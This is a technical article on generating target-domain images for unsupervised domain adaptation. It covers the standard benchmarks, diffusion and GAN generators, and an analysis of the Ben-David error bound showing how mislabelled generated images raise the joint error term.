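# Generating Target-Domain Images for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation, and Whether They Close the Distribution Gap

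## The problem, the benchmarks and the generators

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, and its accuracy usually drops on pictures of a different kind. Amazon's website, for example, has thousands of product photographs of backpacks, mugs and staplers, each labelled with the product's name, but webcam pictures of the same kinds of object come without labels. Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010), in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*, collected both kinds of picture for 31 categories. The Amazon photographs have studio lighting and mostly a single standard viewpoint, while the webcam images are 640 by 480 pixels, with visible noise and colour errors. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture, was trained on Amazon pictures. It was right on 33% of held-out Amazon pictures but only 3% of webcam pictures,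 about the same as random guessing among 31 categories.

Current networks start out much better because they have already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, but their accuracy still drops on a new domain. *Domain-Guided Conditional Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a standard network (ResNet-50) trained on the Amazon pictures gets 77% of the webcam pictures right.

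Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is the task of learning a classifier for one image distribution, the target domain, from labelled images of another, the source domain, plus unlabelled target images. Here Amazon is the source and the webcam is the target. Most UDA methods train the classifier network to extract similar features from both domains. A newer approach uses a generative model to produce labelled images that resemble webcam pictures, then trains the classifier on them, usually together with the real Amazon images. This can only work if the generated images are close enough to the real target images and their labels are right, and either condition can fail.

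### What shifts between domains

Two assumptions about the change between domains recur in this literature, and Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, define them side by side. Write $X$ for the image, $Y$ for its label, and $P_S$ and $P_T$ for the source and target distributions. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes while the correct label for any given image does not:

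$$P_S(X) \neq P_T(X), \qquad P_S(Y \mid X=x) = P_T(Y \mid X=x) \ \text{for every } x.$$

Under label shift, the class proportions change while the images within each class keep their distribution:

$$P_S(Y) \neq P_T(Y), \qquad P_S(X \mid Y=y) = P_T(X \mid Y=y) \ \text{for every } y.$$

A webcam that makes every mug grainy produces covariate shift. If the office had a larger share of mugs than the Amazon collection, that would be label shift. Work on the standard benchmarks also assumes a closed set, meaning that both domains contain exactly the same classes. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Diffusion-Guided Source Data Generation* (Chopra, Kothawade and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption for its own method.

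Most reasoning about UDA assumes covariate shift, which the benchmarks satisfy only roughly. Some labels in Office-31, the benchmark that grew out of the Amazon and webcam collection, are wrong. In *Adaptiope*, Ringwald and Stiefelhagen (2021) show examples of label noise in the Amazon images and clean the dataset by hand to measure the effect of the noise. A mislabelled source image breaks the second condition, because the same image in the target would have a different, correct label. The class proportions also vary, with 7 to 100 images per class according to the dataset table in *Adaptiope*.

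VisDA-2017, a benchmark that goes from computer renderings to photographs, has different problems. Its photographs are crops with a generous margin around one object, so a crop of a rider on a motorcycle could reasonably be labelled "person" or "motorcycle", both of which are classes in the benchmark. The class proportions also differ considerably between the domains. By the counts in *VisDA* (Peng, Usman and colleagues, 2017), cars make up 8% of the renderings and 19% of the photographs, while knives make up 9% and 4%. A more basic problem, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues raise as an objection to label shift, is that no image occurs in both domains. The covariate-shift condition on "any given image" therefore holds trivially and is little help in predicting whether a classifier will transfer.

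### The three benchmarks

Office-31 has three domains. Chopra and colleagues count 2,817 images from Amazon, 795 from a webcam and 498 from a digital SLR camera (DSLR), though the original paper gives 423 for DSLR. Each ordered pair of domains is a transfer task, and the six tasks vary greatly in difficulty. Saenko and colleagues photographed the same five objects per category with both cameras, so going from DSLR to Webcam mostly means recognising the same objects in lower-quality images. The four tasks that include Amazon involve different objects, backgrounds and lighting.

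Office-Home is larger and more varied. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, with about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four domains: Art (such as paintings and sketches), Clipart, Product (objects without a background, from Amazon) and Real-World (ordinary photographs). Adapting from each domain to each of the others gives twelve tasks. The smallest class in Art has 15 images, and the smallest in Clipart has 39.

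VisDA-2017 has only 12 classes but far more images. Peng and colleagues rendered 1,907 3D models from twenty camera angles under four light directions, some of them a second time without texture, which gave 152,397 source images. The target images are 55,388 objects cropped from Microsoft COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 72,372 cropped from YouTube video frames. Peng and colleagues meant the COCO crops for tuning and the YouTube crops for the final test. Later papers report accuracy on the COCO crops instead, and the 207,785 images that Zhang and colleagues count for VisDA-2017 are exactly the renderings plus those crops.

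The benchmarks are scored differently, which affects how to read the results. On Office-31 and Office-Home, a task's accuracy is the share of target images classified correctly, and the headline figure is the mean over the six tasks of Office-31 or the twelve of Office-Home. The Office-31 mean includes the two tasks between DSLR and Webcam, where even a network with no adaptation scores above 96%. A method that gains three points on each of the other four tasks and nothing on these two therefore shows a gain of two points. VisDA-2017 has one task, and its score is the mean of the twelve per-class accuracies, so the 10,401 car images, nearly a fifth of the photographs, count for no more than the 2,075 knife images.

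In all three cases the evaluation is transductive, meaning that each method is tested on the same unlabelled target images it trains on. A benchmark with few target images therefore provides little target data for training.

Webcam has about 26 images per class and DSLR about 16, and the Art domain of Office-Home averages 37. Zhang and colleagues argue that a UDA method cannot model the target distribution accurately from so few examples. This is one of their two reasons for generating more, the other being the size of some domain shifts. On Office-31 they add 200 generated images per class, or 6,200 in all, to a task whose target domain may have only 498 real ones. However, *UDA-Bench* (2024), a controlled comparison of adaptation methods, found that current methods underuse the unlabelled data they already have. If so, more unlabelled target images might not help much, and the value of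 generated images would have to come mainly from their labels. VisDA-2017 fits that reading, since it averages about 4,600 photographs per class and so has no shortage of target images.

### How the downstream learners work

Papers on generated images rarely propose a new classifier. They generate a dataset and hand it to an existing UDA method, the downstream learner. Most downstream learners minimise a loss with the same two parts, which Zhang and colleagues write as

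$$\min_f \ \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_s} \ell(f(x),y) \;+\; \beta\, \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}_s,\mathcal{D}_t).$$

The first part is the ordinary classification loss on the $N_s$ labelled images. The second part, $\mathcal{R}$, uses the unlabelled target images and is weighted by $\beta$. Setting $\beta = 0$ removes adaptation and gives the source-only baseline, which tables usually list as ERM (empirical risk minimisation). Generated images enter through the first part, where researchers either add them to the source set (an augmented source) or use them in its place.

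**Feature alignment** makes $\mathcal{R}$ a distance between the two domains inside the network. Let $u$ be the vector that some layer outputs for an image. One common distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Venkateswara and colleagues apply to the last three layers of their network:

$$d^2 = \big\| \mathbb{E}[\phi(u^s)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(u^t)] \big\|^2 .$$

Here $\phi$ maps the vectors into a much larger space in which differences in spread and shape also show up as differences in the mean. The other common method is adversarial. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict from $u$ whether an image came from the source or the target, while the feature extractor learns to raise the discriminator's error. When the discriminator does no better than chance, the features no longer carry information about the domain.

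Aligning features can cause errors under label shift, when class proportions differ between the source and target. If training on VisDA-2017 aligned the features perfectly and the classifier made no mistakes on the renderings, it would label 8% of the photographs as cars, though 19% are cars. It would also predict too few bicycles, horses, plants and trucks, and the shortfalls for these five classes mean that at least 19% of all the photographs would be mislabeled. Real training aligns features only partly, so actual methods can have a lower error, but alignment still pushes them toward these mistakes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove more generally that once features are at least as well aligned as the class proportions, aligning them further raises the lower bound on the combined source and target error. To correct for this, they estimate how much more or less common each class is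 in the target, using the classifier's confusion matrix on the source and its predictions on the target, and reweight the source images before aligning.

**Minimum class confusion (MCC)** uses only the classifier's predictions on a batch of target images and doesn't compare the domains. The predictions form a table with one row per image and one column per class, after a temperature setting has made the probabilities less extreme. Multiplying the transpose of this table by the table gives a class-by-class matrix, whose entry for "printer" and "projector" is large when many images get sizeable probability for both. An image split evenly between the two adds 0.25 to that entry, while an image at 99% printer adds at most 0.01. MCC gives more weight to images with confident predictions and rescales each row of the matrix to sum to one. Its loss is the sum of the off-diagonal entries divided by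 the number of classes. Lowering this loss pushes the classifier to decide between similar classes, but the loss doesn't measure whether the decision is correct, so it doesn't penalize confidently wrong predictions.

**Environment label smoothing (ELS)** is a small change to adversarial alignment that trains the discriminator on soft domain labels, such as 0.9 for source and 0.1 for target, instead of the usual hard labels of 1 and 0. Zhang and colleagues describe this as protection against noise in the domain labels, since some source images could easily pass for target images and a hard label overstates the difference. Softer labels also keep the discriminator from becoming too confident. This matters with small domains, because a discriminator that has memorised 498 DSLR images separates the domains almost perfectly and gives the feature extractor little useful signal.

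**Safe self-refinement (SSRT)** uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors called tokens. In addition to adversarial alignment, SSRT trains the network to make consistent predictions when its tokens are perturbed. At a randomly chosen layer, it shifts the tokens of one target image part of the way towards those of another, runs the remaining layers, and trains the predictions with and without the shift to agree. It skips images on which the network has low confidence. The method is called "safe" because it guards against collapse by counting how many different classes the network predicts in each batch of target images. If that number suddenly falls, SSRT restores an earlier copy of the weights and starts the refinement again more gently.

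SSRT uses a stronger backbone than the ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 networks usually used with MCC and ELS, so its accuracies are not directly comparable with theirs. *UDA-Bench* also found that adaptation methods help less as backbones improve, which leaves less room for generated images to improve accuracy on a transformer than on a ResNet.

### How the generators work

Two families of generator matter for this problem. The older is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which uses the same kind of contest as adversarial alignment but applies it to whole images. A generator network turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator network learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator is trained to raise the discriminator's error, so its images become harder to distinguish from real ones. If the generator takes a source image as input instead of random numbers, and the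 discriminator compares its output with target images, the GAN learns to translate one domain into the other. Zhang and colleagues note that GANs are unstable to train and need careful tuning, and that diffusion models are better at covering the full variety of a dataset.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its training starts from a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ at one of $T$ levels:

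$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, for instance, the mixture is 0.5 times the image plus about 0.87 times the noise, and by the last level hardly anything of the image remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ gets the noisy image and the level $t$, and its task is to output the noise that went in. The loss is the squared error of that guess, with a weight $\omega_t$ for each level:

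$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\ \omega_t\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2 .$$

To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards, subtracting a little of the predicted noise and adding a little fresh noise at each step:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big) + \sigma_t z .$$

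Here $\alpha_t$ is the factor for a single step, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the factors up to $t$, $z$ is the fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ is its size. The original procedure takes around a thousand steps. Newer samplers need about ten, which makes it practical to generate thousands of training images.

A model of this kind produces images without labels, which are of little use for training a classifier. Class conditioning solves this by giving the network the class $c$ as an extra input, written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. In practice, the network turns the class into a vector and uses it to rescale and shift its activations. After training, a request for class "mug" yields images that should show mugs, and each is labeled "mug". This is an inherited label, because it comes from the request and nobody has checked it against the image. In UDA, the target images have no class labels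 to condition on. One workaround is to run an existing classifier over them and treat its predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true.

Text conditioning replaces the class with a text prompt. A frozen text encoder turns a prompt such as "a mug" into a sequence of vectors, one per word or word fragment. The denoising network uses these vectors through cross-attention, which computes how relevant each vector is to each position in the image and gives that position a mixture of the vectors, weighted by relevance. Cross-attention can also take vectors that do not come from text. *VT-DUDA* (Qi, Berardini and colleagues, 2026) passes in vectors extracted from a source image alongside the text vectors.

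Most large text-to-image models use latent diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image. An encoder maps the image $x_0$ to a smaller array $z_0$, the model adds and removes noise in that array, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Chopra and colleagues start from, compresses a 512 by 512 image with three colour values per pixel into a 64 by 64 array with four values per position, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The noising formula and the loss stay the same, with $z$ in place of $x$.

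These models have seen an enormous range of pictures but nothing in particular of an office through one cheap webcam, so researchers usually fine-tune them on the benchmark's images. Retraining all the weights is expensive, and with a few hundred images it also invites the model to memorise them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it trains two thin matrices whose product is a correction, and the layer computes

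$$y = W_0 x + \lambda\, W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}\, x ,$$

where $W_{\text{up}}$ has $r$ columns, $W_{\text{down}}$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$. With $m = n = 1{,}000$ and $r = 8$, the adapter has 16,000 numbers to learn against the million in $W_0$. The scale $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and setting it to zero gives back the original model. Since an adapter is small and separate, one pretrained model can carry one for the source style and another for the target style, and the sampler can switch between them.

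## When generated images could help in principle

Generated images are worth training on only if they lower the classifier's error on real target images, and nobody can check that directly without target labels. Researchers therefore argue from a theorem in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which gives an upper bound on the target error. The theorem is sound, but the usual way of applying it to generated images has gaps, the largest of which concerns wrong labels.

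### The bound on target error

Ben-David and colleagues treat problems with two classes and fix a family $\mathcal H$ of classifiers in advance, for instance all linear classifiers over some set of features. Every classifier $h$ in the family then satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T) + \lambda .$$

Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ are the target error and the source error, meaning the shares of target and source images that $h$ gets wrong. (A further term allows for estimating the distance from a finite sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows.)

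The distance in the middle measures how differently the family's classifiers can behave on the two domains. Take two classifiers and find how often they disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images. Half the distance is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs:

$$\tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|P_S(h\neq h') - P_T(h\neq h')\big| .$$

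If some pair disagrees on 5% of Amazon pictures and 35% of webcam pictures, the half-distance is at least 0.30.

The last term is the joint error of the best single classifier:

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big].$$

When $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both domains, so there is little reason to expect that fitting the source well will help on the target.

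To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint classifier. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most the half-distance. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the result. The proof doesn't assume two classes, so the inequality also holds for the 31 categories of Office-31, although the allowance for finite samples would need a different derivation.

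A researcher can estimate the source error from labelled source images and the distance between domains from unlabelled images. Ben-David and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two domains apart and converted its error into a distance, but this estimate tends to be too low, so it gives no guaranteed upper limit. Estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels, and with enough of those, adaptation would be unnecessary. In their experiments, which sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, they ignored $\lambda$ as negligible. Their reason was specific to that task, since a classifier that gives positive words positive weight should work for both books and kitchenware.

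The distance also depends heavily on the family of classifiers. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, point out the two extremes. If the family contains only the two constant classifiers, which give every image the same label, the distance between any two domains is zero. If it contains every possible classifier, the distance becomes the total variation, which is at its maximum whenever the two domains have no images in common.

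Deep networks are close to the second extreme. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) used four current image generators to make 32,200 counterparts of real ImageNet photographs. They constructed a classifier with an error of at most 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25% on the real ones. This classifier and an accurate one almost never disagree on generated images but almost always disagree on real ones. The half-distance is therefore close to 1 for any family that contains both, and the bound is uninformative.

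Odunlami and colleagues built this worst case deliberately. Across a varied collection of normally trained networks, they found that errors on generated and real images rose and fell together. They also proved a guarantee for classifiers whose output cannot change abruptly between similar images. The guarantee depends on how many real images have no generated image nearby. So the bound is most useful for identifying what can go wrong, and its numerical value for a deep network means little.

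### Replacing the source with a mixture

Training on an augmented source changes the first domain in the bound. Let $G$ be the distribution of generated images with their inherited labels, and suppose each training image comes from the real source with probability $\alpha$ and from $G$ with probability $1-\alpha$. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\alpha_t$ of diffusion models.) The bound for the mixture is

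$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \alpha\,\varepsilon_S(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_G(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_\alpha,T) + \lambda_\alpha ,$$

where $D_\alpha$ is the mixture and $\lambda_\alpha$ is the smallest value that any classifier in the family can reach for its target error plus its error on the mixture. Ben-David and colleagues prove this for a mixture of any number of sources. The distance from the mixture to the target is at most the weighted average of the two separate distances:

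$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_\alpha,T) \le \alpha\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T) + (1-\alpha)\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(G,T).$$

The main theoretical case for generating images is that, if they are closer to the target than source images are, the average distance to the target across source and generated images is lower than for source images alone.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) make this case in *Diffusion-based Target Sampler for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* for their Target Sampler, a diffusion model trained on pseudo-labeled target images. They combine its output with the source data, so $\alpha$ is the fraction of the combined data that is real. With 200 generated images per class on Office-31, $\alpha$ is about 0.31 when Amazon is the source and 0.07 when DSLR is the source. With 2,000 per class on VisDA-2017, it is about 0.86.

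Their derivation starts from the bound for the augmented source. They define the trained classifier $\hat h$ as the one with the lowest error on the augmented source, so they can replace its error there with that of any other classifier $h$ and keep a valid inequality. (A real downstream learner also minimises an adaptation loss, so it need not find this classifier.) They then split the error and the distance into source and generated parts and arrive at

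$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le \Big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)+C\Big] + \varepsilon_G(h) + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\big[d(G,T)-d(S,T)\big],$$

where $d$ is short for $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ and $C$ stands for the joint error. The first bracket is the ordinary bound without generated images. If generated images are closer to the target than source images are, the last term is negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bound falls when $\varepsilon_G(h)$ is small, and they offer this as a possible explanation of the method's good results.

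The derivation mistakenly sets the error on the augmented source equal to $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_G(h)$. The augmented source is a mixture, so its error is the weighted average $\alpha\varepsilon_S(h)+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon_G(h)$. This average can never exceed the sum, so the final inequality still holds, but it is looser than it should be and makes generated images look worse.

The treatment of $C$ is more serious because it errs in favour of generated images. Zhang and colleagues call it negligible and use the same symbol for the original source and the augmented one. Yet adding generated images changes the joint error, and can change it greatly if their labels are wrong. In their other 2023 paper, on the domain-guided diffusion model, they average the two errors correctly, but $C$ is only an allowance for sample size and the bound omits the joint error.

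### Why the joint error matters

Suppose a generator works perfectly as far as the images go, so that its output has exactly the same distribution as real target images, but a share $\eta$ of the inherited labels is wrong. Consider one of the mislabelled images, say a picture of a mug with the label "stapler". A classifier that answers "mug" is wrong by the inherited label, and one that answers "stapler" is wrong by the true label. Any other answer is wrong by both. Since the same images are equally common in both sets, every classifier satisfies

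$$\varepsilon_G(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\ \ge\ \eta .$$

The joint error is therefore at least $\eta$, however close the generated images are to the target images. A classifier that learns every inherited label, including the wrong ones, has zero error on the generated images. The distance is also zero, so without the joint error the bound would put the classifier's target error at zero, when it is actually $\eta$.

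In the extreme case with two classes, every generated mug is labeled "stapler" and every generated stapler is labeled "mug". The distance is still zero, but a classifier that fits these data perfectly gets every real target image wrong.

Zhao and colleagues showed the same problem in feature alignment with an example on the number line. Source points lie evenly between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 if they are above −1/2. Target points lie evenly between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 if they are below 3/2. The rule "class 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is right on both domains, so the joint error is 0. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 aligns them perfectly on the interval from 0 to 1, but class 1 is then the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Every classifier is now wrong on exactly one domain at each point, so its two errors sum to 1.

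The same example applies to generators that turn source images into target images. Adding 2 to every source point reproduces the target distribution exactly, but each point keeps its source label, which is now wrong. Replacing each $x$ with $1-x$ also reproduces the target distribution exactly, and every label is then correct. Unlabelled target data therefore cannot distinguish the two generators.

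Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that shows the role of labels more clearly. It replaces $\lambda$ with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules, taken over whichever domain gives the smaller value. This term equals $\eta$ when the generated images match the target exactly. It is zero under covariate shift, because the labelling rule is then the same in both domains. Covariate shift is a fairly safe assumption for two sets of photographs labelled by people, but it is not guaranteed for images whose labels come from a prompt or a pseudo-label.

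Pseudo-labels are often wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that ELS classifies 71.9% of target images correctly on average on Office-Home, so about 28% of its pseudo-labels are wrong, compared with about 10% on Office-31. A diffusion model that learned perfectly what images with the pseudo-label "mug" look like would also generate images of other objects in the same proportion as the mislabeled ones. *Noise Optimized Conditional Diffusion for Domain Adaptation* (Luo, Hu and Chen, 2025) traces many failures of adaptation to a shortage of target images with high-confidence pseudo-labels. A classifier similar to the one that supplied the pseudo-labels will also tend to predict the same labels, including the wrong ones, so its error on the generated images can be low even when many labels are wrong.

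Differences in class proportions between domains are another source of joint error. Zhao and colleagues derived the lower bound on combined error under label shift that Tachet des Combes and colleagues later built on, and tested it on handwritten and street-number digits. In those tests, target accuracy under adversarial alignment rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving.

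Generated images could help correct a mismatch in class proportions, because a researcher can decide how many to make of each class. But choosing the right numbers requires knowing the target's proportions. Zhang and colleagues make the same number for every class. On VisDA-2017, adding these images barely changes the share of cars in the source data, which stays at less than half their share of the target photographs.

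### A worked example

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how much mislabelling the bound can tolerate. Suppose half of the training images are real and half are generated, so $\alpha=0.5$. The classifier's source error is 0.02, and the half-distance to the target is 0.30 from the source and 0.10 from the generated images. Some classifier makes no errors on either the source or the target, so the original joint error is zero and the source-only bound is $0.02+0.30=0.32$.

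For the mixture, suppose the trained classifier recognises every generated image correctly and the best joint classifier errs only on the mislabelled ones. The terms are then:

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the mixture | $0.5\times0.02+0.5\times\eta$ | $0.01+0.5\eta$ |
| Half-distance | $0.5\times0.30+0.5\times0.10$ | $0.20$ |
| Joint error | $0.5\times\eta$ | $0.5\eta$ |
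| Bound on target error | | $0.21+\eta$ |

Wrong labels count twice in the new bound, once because the classifier disagrees with them and once in the joint error. The bound is below 0.32 only if fewer than 11% of the inherited labels are wrong. Leaving out the joint error would double this limit to 22%.

The Target Sampler formula gives $0.22+\eta$ for the same numbers, which is almost right, because adding the errors overstates the effect of wrong labels by as much as omitting the joint error understates it. The two mistakes cancel only when the mixture is half and half. With DSLR as the source ($\alpha=0.07$), the published formula puts the break-even point at nearly 19% wrong labels, and with VisDA-2017 ($\alpha=0.86$) at less than 3%. The corrected break-even point is 11% at every weight.

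The break-even point doesn't move because the corrected bound, $0.32\alpha+(0.10+2\eta)(1-\alpha)$, is linear in $\alpha$, so it is always lowest at $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$. With 5% wrong labels, the bound is 0.32 for real source images alone, 0.26 for the half-and-half mixture and 0.20 for generated images alone. By this reasoning, a researcher should train on either the real source images or the generated ones, but not both.

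Experiments on Office-Home contradict this. Zhang and colleagues report that ELS averages 71.9% accuracy with the real source, 71.7% with generated images as the only source, and 73.6% with both. They attribute the weak result of generated images alone to noisy pseudo-labels, which the correct labels of the real source help to offset.

The bound misses the benefit of mixing partly because it replaces the mixture's distance to the target with the average of two distances. The true distance can be smaller than either. If two classifiers disagree ten points more often on source images than on target images, but ten points less often on generated images, these gaps cancel in an even mixture of source and generated images. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse how to combine a small set of labelled target data with a large, less relevant source. They find that an intermediate weight is often best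 because it balances bias against sampling error. Generating more images reduces only the sampling error and does not correct images that look wrong or have wrong labels.

Even a correct calculation would not show whether generated images help, because a smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller error. A classifier with a bound of 0.32 might have a true error of 0.05, while another with a bound of 0.26 has a true error of 0.15. Error can also fall when the bound rises. If the share of wrong inherited labels on Office-Home was close to the 28% for pseudo-labels, the example's numbers would give a larger bound, yet accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

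### What generated images can add

Where could an improvement come from? A generated image depends on four things: the labelled source images, the unlabelled target images, what the models learned in pretraining, and random noise. The pseudo-labels add nothing to this list, since the classifier that produces them learned from the first three. Random noise carries no knowledge of the target labels. Write $Y$ for the true target labels, $D_S$ and $D_T$ for the source data and the unlabelled target images, $W$ for the pretrained weights and $D_G$ for the generated set. Then

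$$I(Y;\,D_G \mid D_S, D_T, W) = 0 ,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Someone who already has the source data, the target images and the pretrained models can learn nothing more about the target labels by looking at the generated images. (A researcher who tunes the generator by checking accuracy on labelled target images breaks this condition, because the labels then leak into the output.)

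Source labels and unlabelled target images may not be enough to determine the target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example with a square cut into four quadrants. Source points fill the upper left and lower right, and target points fill the other two. The rules "class 1 is the right half" and "class 1 is the bottom half" agree at every source point but disagree at every target point, so no quantity of labelled source points or unlabelled target points can show which rule is correct. A generator could fill the target quadrants with labelled points, but its labels would have to follow one of the two rules, and a classifier trained on them would learn that rule even if it is the wrong one.

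One way generated images can still help in practice is through pretraining, if the generator has learned something about the classes or the target style that the classifier has not. The Target Sampler has limited room to benefit from this because its diffusion model and classifier both start from ImageNet. A text-to-image model has been trained on a much wider range of captioned pictures and may have learned, for instance, what a stapler looks like in a poor photograph. However, its captions may not match the benchmark's labels.

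Second, generated images could make existing information easier to use. The equation above applies to an ideal learner that extracts everything from its data, and real networks fall well short of that. Mirror images of training photographs contain no new information about labels, yet training on them commonly improves a classifier. A generator might help in the same way by turning 16 real webcam-style pictures of a mug into 200 varied ones.

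An experiment on Office-Home fits this account. Zhang and colleagues added pseudo-labeled target images directly to the source data, with no generator. Average accuracy was 71.6%, slightly below plain ELS at 71.9%. When they instead used the same kind of pseudo-labels to train the diffusion model and added its output, accuracy reached 73.6%. The pseudo-labels alone therefore cannot explain the gain, which must come from the generator's pretraining, the greater number and variety of images, or both.

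## Producing images by editing real ones

If a model can give a labelled source image the target style without changing the object it shows, the source label stays correct. This produces labelled target-style images without the pseudo-labels that the Target Sampler trains on. Deciding how much to change is difficult, because a light edit leaves the image looking like the source and a heavy one may turn the object into something else.

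### Translating images with GANs

Bousmalis, Silberman and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Domain Adaptation with Generative Adversarial Networks*, built an early method of this kind, PixelDA. Its generator $G$ takes a source image $x^s$ and a vector $z$ of ten random numbers and outputs an image of the same size, so one labelled picture can yield many versions. A discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is a real target image. The two networks train against each other on the adversarial loss

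$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb E_{x^t}\big[\log D(x^t)\big] + \mathbb E_{x^s,z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(x^s,z))\big)\big],$$

which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers. This loss protects only the target appearance. A generator that turned every Amazon mug into a convincing webcam picture of a stapler would satisfy it.

To preserve each source image's class, PixelDA trains a classifier alongside the generator, with a loss that rises when the classifier gives a translated image any label other than the source label. If the classifier saw only translated images, the generator could draw every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 3 while the classifier learned to call them 1 and 2, and the loss would still be low. Bousmalis and colleagues prevented this by also training the classifier on the original source images, where a 1 still looks like a 1.

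The researchers tested the effect of training on source images as well as translated ones by running the same settings ten times from different random starting weights. The source images were computer renderings of eleven small objects, and the target images were photographs of the same objects. With translated images alone, accuracy had a standard deviation of 22 points across the runs. Adding the source images cut it to 2. When the object's pixels are known, a further loss can penalise changes in the contrast between them, which discourages changes of shape while allowing uniform changes in brightness. With this loss, classification accuracy varied slightly less between runs, but estimates of the objects' 3D orientation varied more.

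PixelDA did very well where the domains differ only in surface appearance. In a test that went from handwritten digits (MNIST) to the same kind of digits blended into colour photographs (MNIST-M), its classifier reached 98.2% accuracy, compared with 63.6% without adaptation and 96.4% for a classifier trained on labelled target digits. On the eleven objects, accuracy rose from 47.3% to nearly 100%.

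However, a much simpler method gets most of the gain on the objects. Bousmalis and colleagues replaced the renderings' black backgrounds with random ImageNet crops, trained on these images without a GAN, and reached 91.2% accuracy. PixelDA reached 94.2% from the black-background renderings. Both results used colour images without depth. Bousmalis and colleagues also tuned every method on about 1,000 labelled target images, which strict UDA does not allow, and avoided the Office images because of label errors. PixelDA assumes that the domains differ in noise, resolution, lighting and colour, and the shift from Amazon to webcam images goes well beyond that.

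Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2017), in *CyCADA*, added two safeguards that do not depend on knowing which pixels matter. The cycle-consistency loss uses a second generator, which translates target images into the source style, and penalises any difference between an image and its round trip:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb E_{x^s}\big\|G_{T\to S}(G_{S\to T}(x^s))-x^s\big\|_1 + \mathbb E_{x^t}\big\|G_{S\to T}(G_{T\to S}(x^t))-x^t\big\|_1 .$$

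This protects the content in general, because the translated image must hold enough information to recover the original. The semantic-consistency loss protects the class. It uses a classifier $f_S$, trained on the source and then frozen. If $p(x)$ is the label that $f_S$ gives an image before translation, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sem}} = \mathbb E_{x^s}\,\ell\big(f_S(G_{S\to T}(x^s)),\,p(x^s)\big) + \mathbb E_{x^t}\,\ell\big(f_S(G_{T\to S}(x^t)),\,p(x^t)\big),$$

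where $\ell$ is the classification loss.

Cycle consistency alone does not ensure that an edited image keeps its class. In the number-line example of Zhao and colleagues, adding 2 to every source point makes every label wrong, but subtracting 2 recovers the original points exactly, so the cycle loss is zero.

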